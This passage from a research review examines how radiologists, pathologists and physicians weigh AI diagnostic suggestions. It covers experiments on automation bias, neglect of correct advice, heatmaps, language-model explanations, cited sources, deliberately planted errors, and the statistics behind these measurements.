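If showing the AI's probability sometimes makes radiologists worse, a hospital could decide case by case who reads the image. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best rule of this kind from their data. The rule uses the AI's probability for each X-ray to assign the decision to the AI alone, to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's output, or to a radiologist who does. It minimises the combined cost of errors and radiologists' time, with the time priced at $10 per case. The researchers inferred from participants'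 treatment choices that a false alarm costs about half as much as a missed finding. They had no dollar figure for a missed finding, so they tried a wide range of values.

For airspace opacity, the best rule leaves almost every case to the AI if a missed finding costs less than $100. When a missed finding is costly enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases and decide most of those without seeing the AI's probability. The version of the rule that leads to the fewest costly errors does better than radiologists working alone and saves $4.90 of their time per case.

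The AI's probability helps radiologists most in the cases where they are least needed. When the probability is very low, seeing it improves their readings, but the AI alone is still more accurate. When it is in the middle of the scale, radiologists are more accurate than the AI, and seeing its output makes them less accurate. Radiologists who weighed the probability correctly would work with the AI far more often once a missed finding costs more than $100. Even at $10,000, the rule for assigning cases would leave 21% of them to the AI, because a radiologist who reasoned correctly would reach the same decision as the AI and reviewing the case would waste their time.

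This is a calculation from experimental data, and no hospital has tested the rule in this study. It treats one finding at a time, whereas a radiologist reading a real X-ray has to look for everything. It also assumes that radiologists would read the same way if they knew they were getting only certain kinds of cases, but a radiologist who receives an X-ray without an AI probability could infer that the AI's prediction was uncertain. The share of cases that should go to the AI depends on its accuracy, which varied considerably with the choice of standard.

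### The same evidence with a different label

The chest X-ray study had to estimate how informative the AI was for each case. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) avoided that step by inventing a diagnostic tool and telling doctors how accurate it was. The experiment ran at the end of 2025 with 372 primary care physicians from more than a fifth of Denmark's clinics. They read six descriptions of patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, they estimated the probability of infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics, then saw a positive or negative result from the tool and answered again.

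Some physicians received a result from an AI tool that used the patient's medical records, and others received one from a urine dipstick, a cheap test they use routinely. Both detected 80% of infections and gave a negative result for 60% of patients without one. A positive result is therefore twice as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones (80% against 40%), and a negative result is a third as common (20% against 60%). A physician who reasoned correctly would respond to both sources in the same way.

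The physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI result. This difference in averages came largely from physicians who hardly used the AI. In the AI group, 34.1% changed their estimates by less than three points in at least four of the six cases, compared with 6.7% in the dipstick group.

Huang and colleagues used a model of the same form as the one for the radiologists, with separate weights for positive and negative results. For a physician who starts at 50%, their estimates imply these final probabilities:

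| Result | Correct answer | Dipstick label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

The physicians gave dipstick results almost exactly the weight they deserved. They gave positive AI results close to the right weight, but negative ones only about half. That difference remained among physicians who used the AI. Huang and colleagues suggest that doctors learn in training that a negative dipstick is good at ruling infection out, but have no such rule for a new tool, even when its accuracy is on the screen. The difference affected treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to drop the plan after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

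Physicians who ignored the AI tended to mention distrust of the tool or of AI in general, and said they couldn't see how it worked. They did not differ from the others in how well they prescribed antibiotics in their own practice, but their clinics used less technology. The physicians' comments don't suggest that they ignored the AI to avoid counting the same facts twice, though that would have been a good reason to discount it somewhat. The tool drew on patients' histories, and the case descriptions already included some of that information, whereas a dipstick is a fresh measurement.

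The second part of the experiment also counts against that defense. The physicians saw three more cases, each with an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. Some read on every screen that the AI had already used the dipstick result, while others were told that the two results were independent. If the physicians had reasoned correctly, their estimates would have moved 7.3 points less when the results overlapped. Their estimates moved by almost the same amount in both conditions, and the data rule out a reduction of more than about 3 points. Adding a positive dipstick that the AI had already used nearly doubled antibiotic prescriptions compared with the AI result alone. This is better evidence of dependence neglect than the X-ray study because the researchers told the physicians about the overlap.

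### Where doctors follow an AI more closely

Doctors don't always neglect an AI's prediction. *Impact of a Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support Tool on Antibiotic Prescribing* (2026) describes emergency clinicians who faced the same kind of decision as the Danish physicians, with software displaying the probability of a urinary infection. The effect was largest for a patient with a serious complication of diabetes and a moderately abnormal urine test, for whom the software displayed 82.7%. In that case, 21.4% of clinicians prescribed antibiotics without the software and 68.5% did with it. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a displayed 82.7% is much stronger evidence than a positive result from a tool that wrongly flags 40% of healthy patients. Whether the clinicians gave the 82.7% too much weight depends on how accurate it was.

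Doctors also have more to gain when an AI tells them something they don't already know. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians wrote plans for 200 clinical scenarios and could revise them after reading an AI's recommendations. The share of plans that followed medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Ratings improved for 25.5% of plans and fell for 3.0%. Many of the first plans left out a test, a standard treatment or a safety check, and a recommendation can fill such a gap without the doctor having to weigh probabilities. The gain was greatest in specialist cases, where adherence rose from 30.2% to 60.4% and physicians kept only 7.5% of their first plans unchanged. Some of the improvement could have come from a second look at the case, and a plan that follows guidelines doesn't necessarily make a patient better.

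Familiarity with the AI may also matter. The Danish physicians encountered a hypothetical tool once and were never told whether it had been right. Huang and colleagues cite early evidence from radiologists who read lung scans with AI and received feedback over time. The radiologists gradually rejected the AI's information less often, but they still rejected it sometimes.

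## What happens when radiologists and pathologists are shown a wrong reading

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw whatever probabilities the software produced. Other researchers deliberately show professionals wrong suggestions, or single out images that real software misread, to see how many people make the same mistake.

### Twelve wrong categories in forty mammograms

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms and showed them a suggested category for each one, supposedly from an AI system but actually simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, so the radiologists had reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

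| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. Experience helped most clearly when suggestions were too high. On the researchers' measure of bias toward such suggestions, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 and very experienced ones 1.2.

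The radiologists did not simply copy the suggestions, since every group got about a fifth of the mammograms wrong even when the correct category was on the screen. Inexperienced radiologists also accepted most of the wrong suggestions. At these rates, they would get about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right, compared with 70% if they had copied every suggestion.

It is harder to tell how many readings the wrong suggestions turned from right to wrong, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have got 75% right on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 55 percentage points and right ones raised it by 5. If they would have got only 50% right, the loss and the gain were both about 30 points. The results fit both possibilities. Also, if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder to read than the others, some of the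 gap in accuracy would have appeared whatever the suggestions were.

The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparison. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that software in clinical use is wrong far less often than 12 times in 40, and that no patient depended on these readings. Sánchez takes the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong suggestions, but does not treat the size of the drop as an estimate for real clinics. The effect in clinics could be smaller, but it could also be larger, because radiologists who see an error every few cases have more chance to grow wary than those who see one a month.

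### The same images with and without AI

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's national breast screening programme as they interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. Sánchez reports that for cancers the software failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

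Chance differences between two readings are less of a worry here than in the before-and-after studies described earlier, because Taib and colleagues grouped the cases by the software's mistakes rather than by the readers' first answers. Lucky and unlucky readings should therefore roughly cancel out. But they had only ten readers and deliberately included many software errors.

The eye tracking suggests how the readers missed these cancers. They looked less often and for less time at cases in which the software had overlooked something, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. False alarms did less damage. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the readers dealt well with prompts on healthy tissue, and that correct prompts did not change where they looked. In an earlier eye-tracking study described by Hall (2025), however, 12 radiologists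 who read 150 mammograms looked longer at the lesions when they had AI, though their sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) did not change.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, studied false alarms in more detail. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 brain scans. They read each scan once with commercial AI software and once without, at least four weeks apart. Half of the scans carried at least one false mark. Each session mixed scans with and without AI, so practice could not favour one condition. Kim and colleagues told the radiologists to look at the marks before the original images.

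Three of the radiologists had a year or less of experience with brain imaging. Without AI, they rated the falsely marked spots as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings. With AI, the number fell to 7, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three most experienced radiologists rated the spots as certainly free of an aneurysm 19 times both with and without AI.

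Years of practice protected the radiologists in Munich but not the screening readers in Britain, possibly because the errors were of different kinds. An expert can inspect a falsely marked spot and dismiss it, but has nothing to inspect when a mark is missing. The groups were so small that this is only a plausible explanation.

A wrong suggestion can also change what a doctor does without changing what the doctor believes. Two of Kim's radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted because of the possible legal consequences. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. They chose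 a wrong category but the right management in only 4.3% of readings. Brewer and colleagues found the opposite with irrelevant numbers, which changed doctors' probability estimates but not their treatment choices. Unlike an arbitrary number, an AI's risk estimate is something a doctor may have to justify ignoring.

Deference to machines does not seem to be the main reason wrong readings mislead physicians. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or from a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), radiologists gave a second opinion after a first reading by AI or by a colleague. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had made that reading. Final accuracy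 was still lower when the AI read first (80.8%, against 85.0% when a colleague did), because the software raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold.

### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

Pathologists often estimate by eye the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Laboratories need this figure before they test a tumour's DNA, because a mutation can be missed if the sample has too few tumour cells. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, 28 pathology staff, most with more than 15 years' experience, each made this estimate for 20 images alone and again two weeks later with AI. In both rounds, a countdown limited them to ten seconds per image for half the set.

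The errors in this experiment were real mistakes by a working cell detector, not planted ones. Its output was highly accurate for about half the images and quite inaccurate for the rest, partly because many of the images came from collections it had not been trained on.

The estimates were better with AI overall. The average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But among the 560 readings with AI, 38 were negative consultations, in which a correct first judgment became wrong, and only 29 corrected a wrong first judgment. Estimates can improve while verdicts get worse because many improvements, such as one from 60% to 45%, don't cross the 25% cut-off.

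The regression weights of 0.55 for the expert's first estimate and 0.44 for the AI's figure suffer from the repeat-reading problem described earlier. An appendix to the paper splits the readings according to which estimate was closer to the truth:

| Closer to the truth | Weight of first estimate | Weight of AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| The expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts relied less on poor suggestions but could not disregard them. But separating good suggestions from poor ones makes the repeat-reading problem worse. The AI tends to be closer to the truth than the expert when the expert's first estimate was off by chance. A second estimate will then usually be nearer the truth, and so nearer the AI's figure, even if the expert never sees that figure.

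The simple model used earlier, in which true values have a variance of 400 and errors a variance of 225, shows how much worse. If the errors follow a bell curve, sorting the cases by which estimate is closer leaves the closer one with an error variance of (1 − 2/π) × 225, or about 82, and the other with (1 + 2/π) × 225, or about 368. A regression that predicts a fresh estimate then gives the closer one a weight of

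(1/82) ÷ (1/400 + 1/82 + 1/368), or about 0.70,

and the other a weight of about 0.16. So an AI figure that nobody had seen would appear to get a weight of 0.70 when it was good and 0.16 when it was poor. The reported 0.74 is hardly higher than that. The reported 0.30 is well above 0.16, which fits a real pull from bad suggestions, but the variances in the model are invented and cannot tell us how strong the pull was.

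### Time pressure, experience and confidence

The countdown raised the AI's weight in the regression from 0.41 to 0.48. Part of that rise is probably an artefact too. People in a hurry make noisier first estimates, which predict their later estimates less well, so the regression gives more weight to the AI's figure. The average error of the unaided estimates grew by about 13% under the countdown, equivalent to a 27% increase in error variance. In the simple model, that alone would raise the weight of an unseen AI figure from 0.39 to 0.43, about half of the increase Rosbach and colleagues found.

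Negative consultations were equally frequent with and without time pressure, with 19 in each condition. The estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure, off by 27.8 points on average compared with 19.4 without it. But with so few cases and such widely varying errors, chance could easily produce this difference. Findings from earlier studies cited in the paper conflict on whether people in a hurry rely on automation more or less. A countdown on each image also differs from the usual pressure in a pathology department, which comes from the number of samples waiting.

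More experienced staff relied on the AI less. The normalised weight fell by 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of experience. Experts may trust their own judgment more, as Rosbach and colleagues suggest. They may also be more consistent from one reading to the next, because a person whose two readings agree gets a low normalised weight whatever they think of the software.

The evidence on the effect of experience is stronger in studies that separate right AI suggestions from wrong ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's reading and a heatmap. Right readings raised accuracy by about as much among students (13.0 points) as among all participants (13.4 points), but wrong readings lowered it by 9.6 points among students and 4.8 points overall. In the mammogram experiment, too, the three groups did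 equally well with right suggestions and differed only with wrong ones. Novices can still gain the most from AI if they start far behind. In Kim and colleagues' study, the least experienced radiologists found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with AI, while the others had almost no room to improve.

Pathology staff who felt more confident in an estimate made alone moved slightly less toward the AI's suggestion, though this result was borderline. Those who felt more confident in an estimate made with AI had moved more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that reassurance from the software may increase dependence on it. The reverse is just as plausible, because agreeing with the software gives a person a reason to feel confident. Average confidence rose with AI, from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale, so a doctor's confidence is a poor guide to whether a suggestion is wrong.

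*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a larger pathology trial that avoids the repeat-reading problem. In this crossover trial, one randomly chosen group of pathologists began with AI and the other without it, and then they switched. In the first round, when nobody had seen a case before, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.48 times as high with AI. Including the second round barely changed the result. Pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the AI's output in 0.6% of readings, and 0.2% of readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. These figures are lower than the 7% in the tumour-cell experiment, but they don't show that lung pathologists are better at resisting mistakes, because the software was seldom wrong and gave them few mistakes to resist.

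### Better screening with some worse readings

A randomised trial in Sweden tested AI in ordinary breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The software also helped these radiologists detect suspicious areas.

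Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms did not increase. Sánchez notes that radiologists also had about 44% fewer readings.

In these percentages, a missed cancer is one that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The main change was that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without. That rise alone would have brought the detection rate to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding cancers that doctors would probably not otherwise have diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did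 not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

Individual readings can still contain serious errors despite a net benefit of this kind. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports Norwegian results for the software version used in the Swedish trial. That version gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening and to 45% of those found later.

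In a hypothetical group of 100 cancers, radiologists would find 74 without AI. At the Norwegian rates, the software gives its top score to about 64 of those 74 and to about 12 of the 26 that the radiologists would miss. AI could therefore help them find those 12, but it could also lead them to overlook the 10 that they would have found but the software rates lower. If they find 11 of the 12 and overlook 4 of the 10, the total rises from 74 to 81. That is about the same improvement as in Sweden, but four women miss an early diagnosis because the software gave their cancers a low score.

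This is an illustration, since a high score does not guarantee that a radiologist can see the tumour. The trial's totals would be the same if AI had helped find seven more cancers and caused none to be missed. Anchoring would also not explain every missed cancer. Scans with low scores were read by one radiologist instead of two, so a cancer could be missed even if that radiologist ignored the software.

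Whether the software helps on average depends on how often it is wrong. If a right suggestion raises accuracy by g points and a wrong one lowers it by h, average accuracy falls only when the software is wrong in more than g ÷ (g + h) of cases. With the figures from the X-ray study, that threshold is 13.4 ÷ (13.4 + 4.8), or 74%. For students, it is 58%. Both thresholds assume that people would trust the software just as much if it were usually wrong, which is unlikely, but they show why software can mislead people in some cases and still raise their accuracy on average.

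The balance also depends on how common the disease is. More than half of the scans in Kim and colleagues' test showed an aneurysm, but only about 2% of people have one. Suppose inexperienced radiologists read scans of 1,000 people, of whom 20 have an aneurysm, and the software puts a false mark on 200 of the healthy ones. If the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, they would find six more aneurysms. In the test, their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though chance could explain the drop. If the drop were real, they would also wrongly report an aneurysm in 30 more of those 200 healthy people. Whether finding six more aneurysms justifies 30 more false alarms depends on the harm of each kind of error, which average accuracy does not measure.

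### After the software is switched off

Most of these studies measure what people do while a suggestion is on the screen. Sánchez found only one study that directly tested whether routine use of AI weakens doctors' unaided performance. It followed 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland, who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The endoscopists found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced detection software, and in 22.4% of those they performed without it in the three months after.

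The fall of 6 percentage points could plausibly be anything from about 2 to 10. Its cause is also uncertain. The endoscopists may have come to rely on the software to flag abnormalities, but the researchers did not assign anyone at random, and the patients examined without AI could have differed between the two periods. The software does seem to help while it is running. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, it raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

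In the lung pathology trial, half of the pathologists worked with AI first and without it afterwards, which allows a short-term check on whether using AI made them worse on their own. If it had, the advantage of AI would have looked larger in the second round, but there was no reliable difference between the rounds. This is some reassurance about brief exposure, but it provides little evidence about months of daily use.

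Neither study followed individual wrong readings. A pathologist who accepts a mistaken diagnosis from software might repeat the mistake on the next similar slide, even without the software. The experiment in which people learned to imitate an algorithm's past risk estimates makes this plausible, but testing it would require planting a consistent error in the AI's readings, removing the AI, and comparing the pathologists with colleagues who had never seen those readings.

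## Suggested diagnoses that come with reasons

When software gives only a probability or a category, a doctor can weigh it but has no argument to check. Many newer systems also give a reason, such as a coloured area on an X-ray, a paragraph of argument or a passage from a textbook. A doctor who finds a flaw in the reason can reject the diagnosis, but a reason can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing, especially if it looks as good as the reasons given for right ones.

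### Heatmaps on the wrong part of the X-ray

The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible, so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians catch errors through such a review. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

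The participants judged two cases without AI and then six with AI predictions. Three of the six predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and three from models that the researchers deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For the model that relied on age, the heatmap highlighted features such as bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

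| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from working alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73% | – |
| Accurate model | about 76% | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heatmap | about 77% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | about 62% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | about 64% | −9.1 points |

Most of the loss in accuracy came from diagnosing illnesses the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the flaws obvious and expected participants to notice them. Many may not have known what to look for. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of participants were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased.

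The data are too imprecise to show whether the heatmaps mitigated the harm, although Jabbour and colleagues conclude that they did not. Among clinicians who saw biased predictions, accuracy was 2.3 points higher with heatmaps, but the true difference could plausibly be from −2.7 to 7.2 points. At the upper end, heatmaps would have undone almost two-thirds of the harm. Clinicians who saw a heatmap of the wrong body part still did clearly worse than they had alone.

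A heatmap also explains little, because it shows where the model found its evidence but not what the evidence was. A clinician who sees coloured bones has to know that the colours stand for influence, and then work out that bones shouldn't influence a rating for pneumonia. If the colours fall on the lungs, the clinician still can't tell whether the model responded to an infection or to fluid from a failing heart. Even when the AI is helpful, highlighting may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions and to 88.5% when highlighting was added, but the second increase could have been due to chance.

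### A bare diagnosis, a list or an argument

Language models can explain their suggestions in words, which can include what a heatmap leaves out. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from a short description and one or two images. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

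Compared with the control group, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the bare diagnosis, 2.5 points higher with the list and 12.2 points higher with the argument. Only the last difference was too large to put down to chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that an argument helps doctors notice when the AI is wrong. Their breakdown of how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 (for the list, its first entry) gives that explanation only partial support:

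| Form of the suggestion | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Argument | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read an argument for a diagnosis rejected wrong diagnoses far more often than those who read a list of five possibilities, but no more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. The list therefore seems to have been the harmful format. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. The radiologists who read an argument do not seem to have checked it closely, because mistakes in it did not make them less likely to accept a right diagnosis.

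Part of the argument's advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it argued step by step, 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis and 13 with the first entry on its list. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms were equally right or equally wrong, the argument had no significant advantage, though this comparison excluded the cases where it could have made the most difference. In a regression that adjusted for GPT-4's mistakes, the argument still had an advantage. The argument may have helped radiologists somewhat, but probably less than the headline figure suggests.

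*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from earlier clinical studies that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. The effect seems to depend on expertise. The paper describes an experiment on skin diagnoses, run by Xu and colleagues, in which explanations written by a language model increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

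### Sources that seem to support the answer

A citation should be easier to check than an argument, because the doctor can read the passage and see whether it backs the answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a system called CORA that searches medical texts and shows the passages behind its answer. In the experiment, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model with downloadable weights. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 written questions alone. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer, judged whether each passage contained enough information to support it, and could then change their own answer.

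Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, 17 of them after a wrong answer from CORA. Their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought a passage supported that answer:

| Situation | A passage seemed to support CORA | No passage did |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | adopted CORA's answer in 93 of 121 cases (77%) | adopted it in 17 of 50 (34%) |
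| CORA wrong, physician right at first | kept own answer in 8 of 23 cases (35%) | kept it in 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues treat the 35% as a safety risk, and for the patients concerned it would be, but the physicians may not have reasoned badly. In 144 cases, CORA and the physician disagreed, one of them was right, and a passage seemed supportive. CORA was right in 121 of these cases (84%), so a physician who switched every time would have gained far more correct answers than they lost. Physicians who adopted all of CORA's answers would have scored about 87.5%, five points more than they did.

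In the same data, a doctor learns more when a passage seems not to support CORA's answer than when it seems to support it. Three physicians rated the passages for 192 of the questions. By majority rating, passages seemed to support about 85% of CORA's right answers and 46% of its wrong ones. Apparent support therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.9 (85 ÷ 46). Passages seemed unsupportive for the other 15% of right answers and 54% of wrong ones, so an apparent lack of support divides the odds by about 3.6 (54 ÷ 15).

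Nobody varied the passages at random, so the link between support and switching may run in either direction. A physician who already half believes CORA's answer will probably judge its sources more generously. The 35% is based on only 23 decisions, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. An earlier study cited by Chanda and colleagues provides better evidence that citations themselves create trust. Lay people in that study said they trusted answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones.

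### Planted errors and AI-trained physicians

Hospitals often propose training as a remedy. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual resources and, if they wished, diagnostic advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers left the advice unaltered for 22 physicians and inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases for the other 22.

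Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. They assessed the accuracy of the possible diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against them, and the next steps proposed. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the errors, a gap of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The participating physicians' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

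If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *when ai steers clinicians wrong*, a later summary of the trial, reports that only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the loss would have been larger among physicians who read the advice. But the errors may have affected other cases too, because a physician who caught one could have begun to doubt good advice on the next case.

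The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to the AI's influence. It cannot show whether training helped, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points too, or 25. In a smaller 2026 pilot, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, second-year medical students heard a lecture on the limits of AI and then worked through cases with a chatbot. They still did not reliably distinguish its helpful from its harmful influence.

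A warning might work better if it came with the case instead of months earlier, but none of the experiments described here randomly assigned clinicians to receive one. The closest test is the Danish urine dipstick experiment, where a note on every screen that the AI had already used the dipstick result made almost no difference to physicians' estimates. A general warning could also do harm if it makes people doubt everything. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports that, in an art task for non-experts, the people who did best with misleading advice tended to do worse with correct advice. Dermatology professionals showed a weaker version of this pattern. They kept 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but adopted its answer only 10% of the time when it was right and they were wrong. Training that helped them keep their right answers might not be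 worthwhile if it also made them less likely to accept correct advice.

### Trials with newer models

In the Pakistani trial, physicians who read wrong advice might sometimes have made the same mistake without it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to count such cases. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while software based on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors saw the suggestions in a random subset of the consultations. In the others the software ran unseen, so the researchers knew what it would have displayed.

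With the suggestions on screen, the doctors included a correct diagnosis among their three best guesses in 74.6% of consultations, against 62.3% without. When the software's leading suggestion was wrong, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't, so about two-thirds of the matches would have happened anyway. The 17-point difference could be due to the software's influence or to chance, since the trial had fewer than a hundred such consultations. One of the three researchers works for the software's maker.

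The most advanced model in these trials was GPT-5.4, which Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested in a later version of *First, do NOHARM*. They asked 101 American generalist physicians to write plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Physicians wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but many used it little, and they often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. A plan that combined the physician's ideas with all of GPT-5.4's would have scored higher than either alone.

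Physicians also neglected AI advice in an earlier study. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found no significant benefit from giving physicians GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Better models have made the advice more valuable, but physicians still leave much of it unused.

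It is unknown whether better models, which make fewer errors, also make each remaining error more persuasive. Wu and colleagues did not deliberately include errors, and the trials that report the effects of right and wrong advice separately used GPT-4, GPT-4o or Llama-4 Scout, all well behind the best models of late 2026. CORA would have given roughly half as many wrong answers with GPT-5 in place of Llama-4 Scout, judging by its scores on a larger set of questions, but Chanda and colleagues did not show the GPT-5 answers to physicians.

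### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

Wu and colleagues warn that accurate systems earn trust, which makes the errors that remain harder to notice. Some of this has nothing to do with laziness or bias. Take 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses by a doctor who is right 75% of the time, and suppose that the doctor and the AI make unrelated mistakes:

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
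|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 350 | 260 |
| AI wrong, doctor right | 150 | 15 |
| AI right, doctor wrong | 200 | 245 |
| Chance that the AI is right when they disagree | 57% | 94% |

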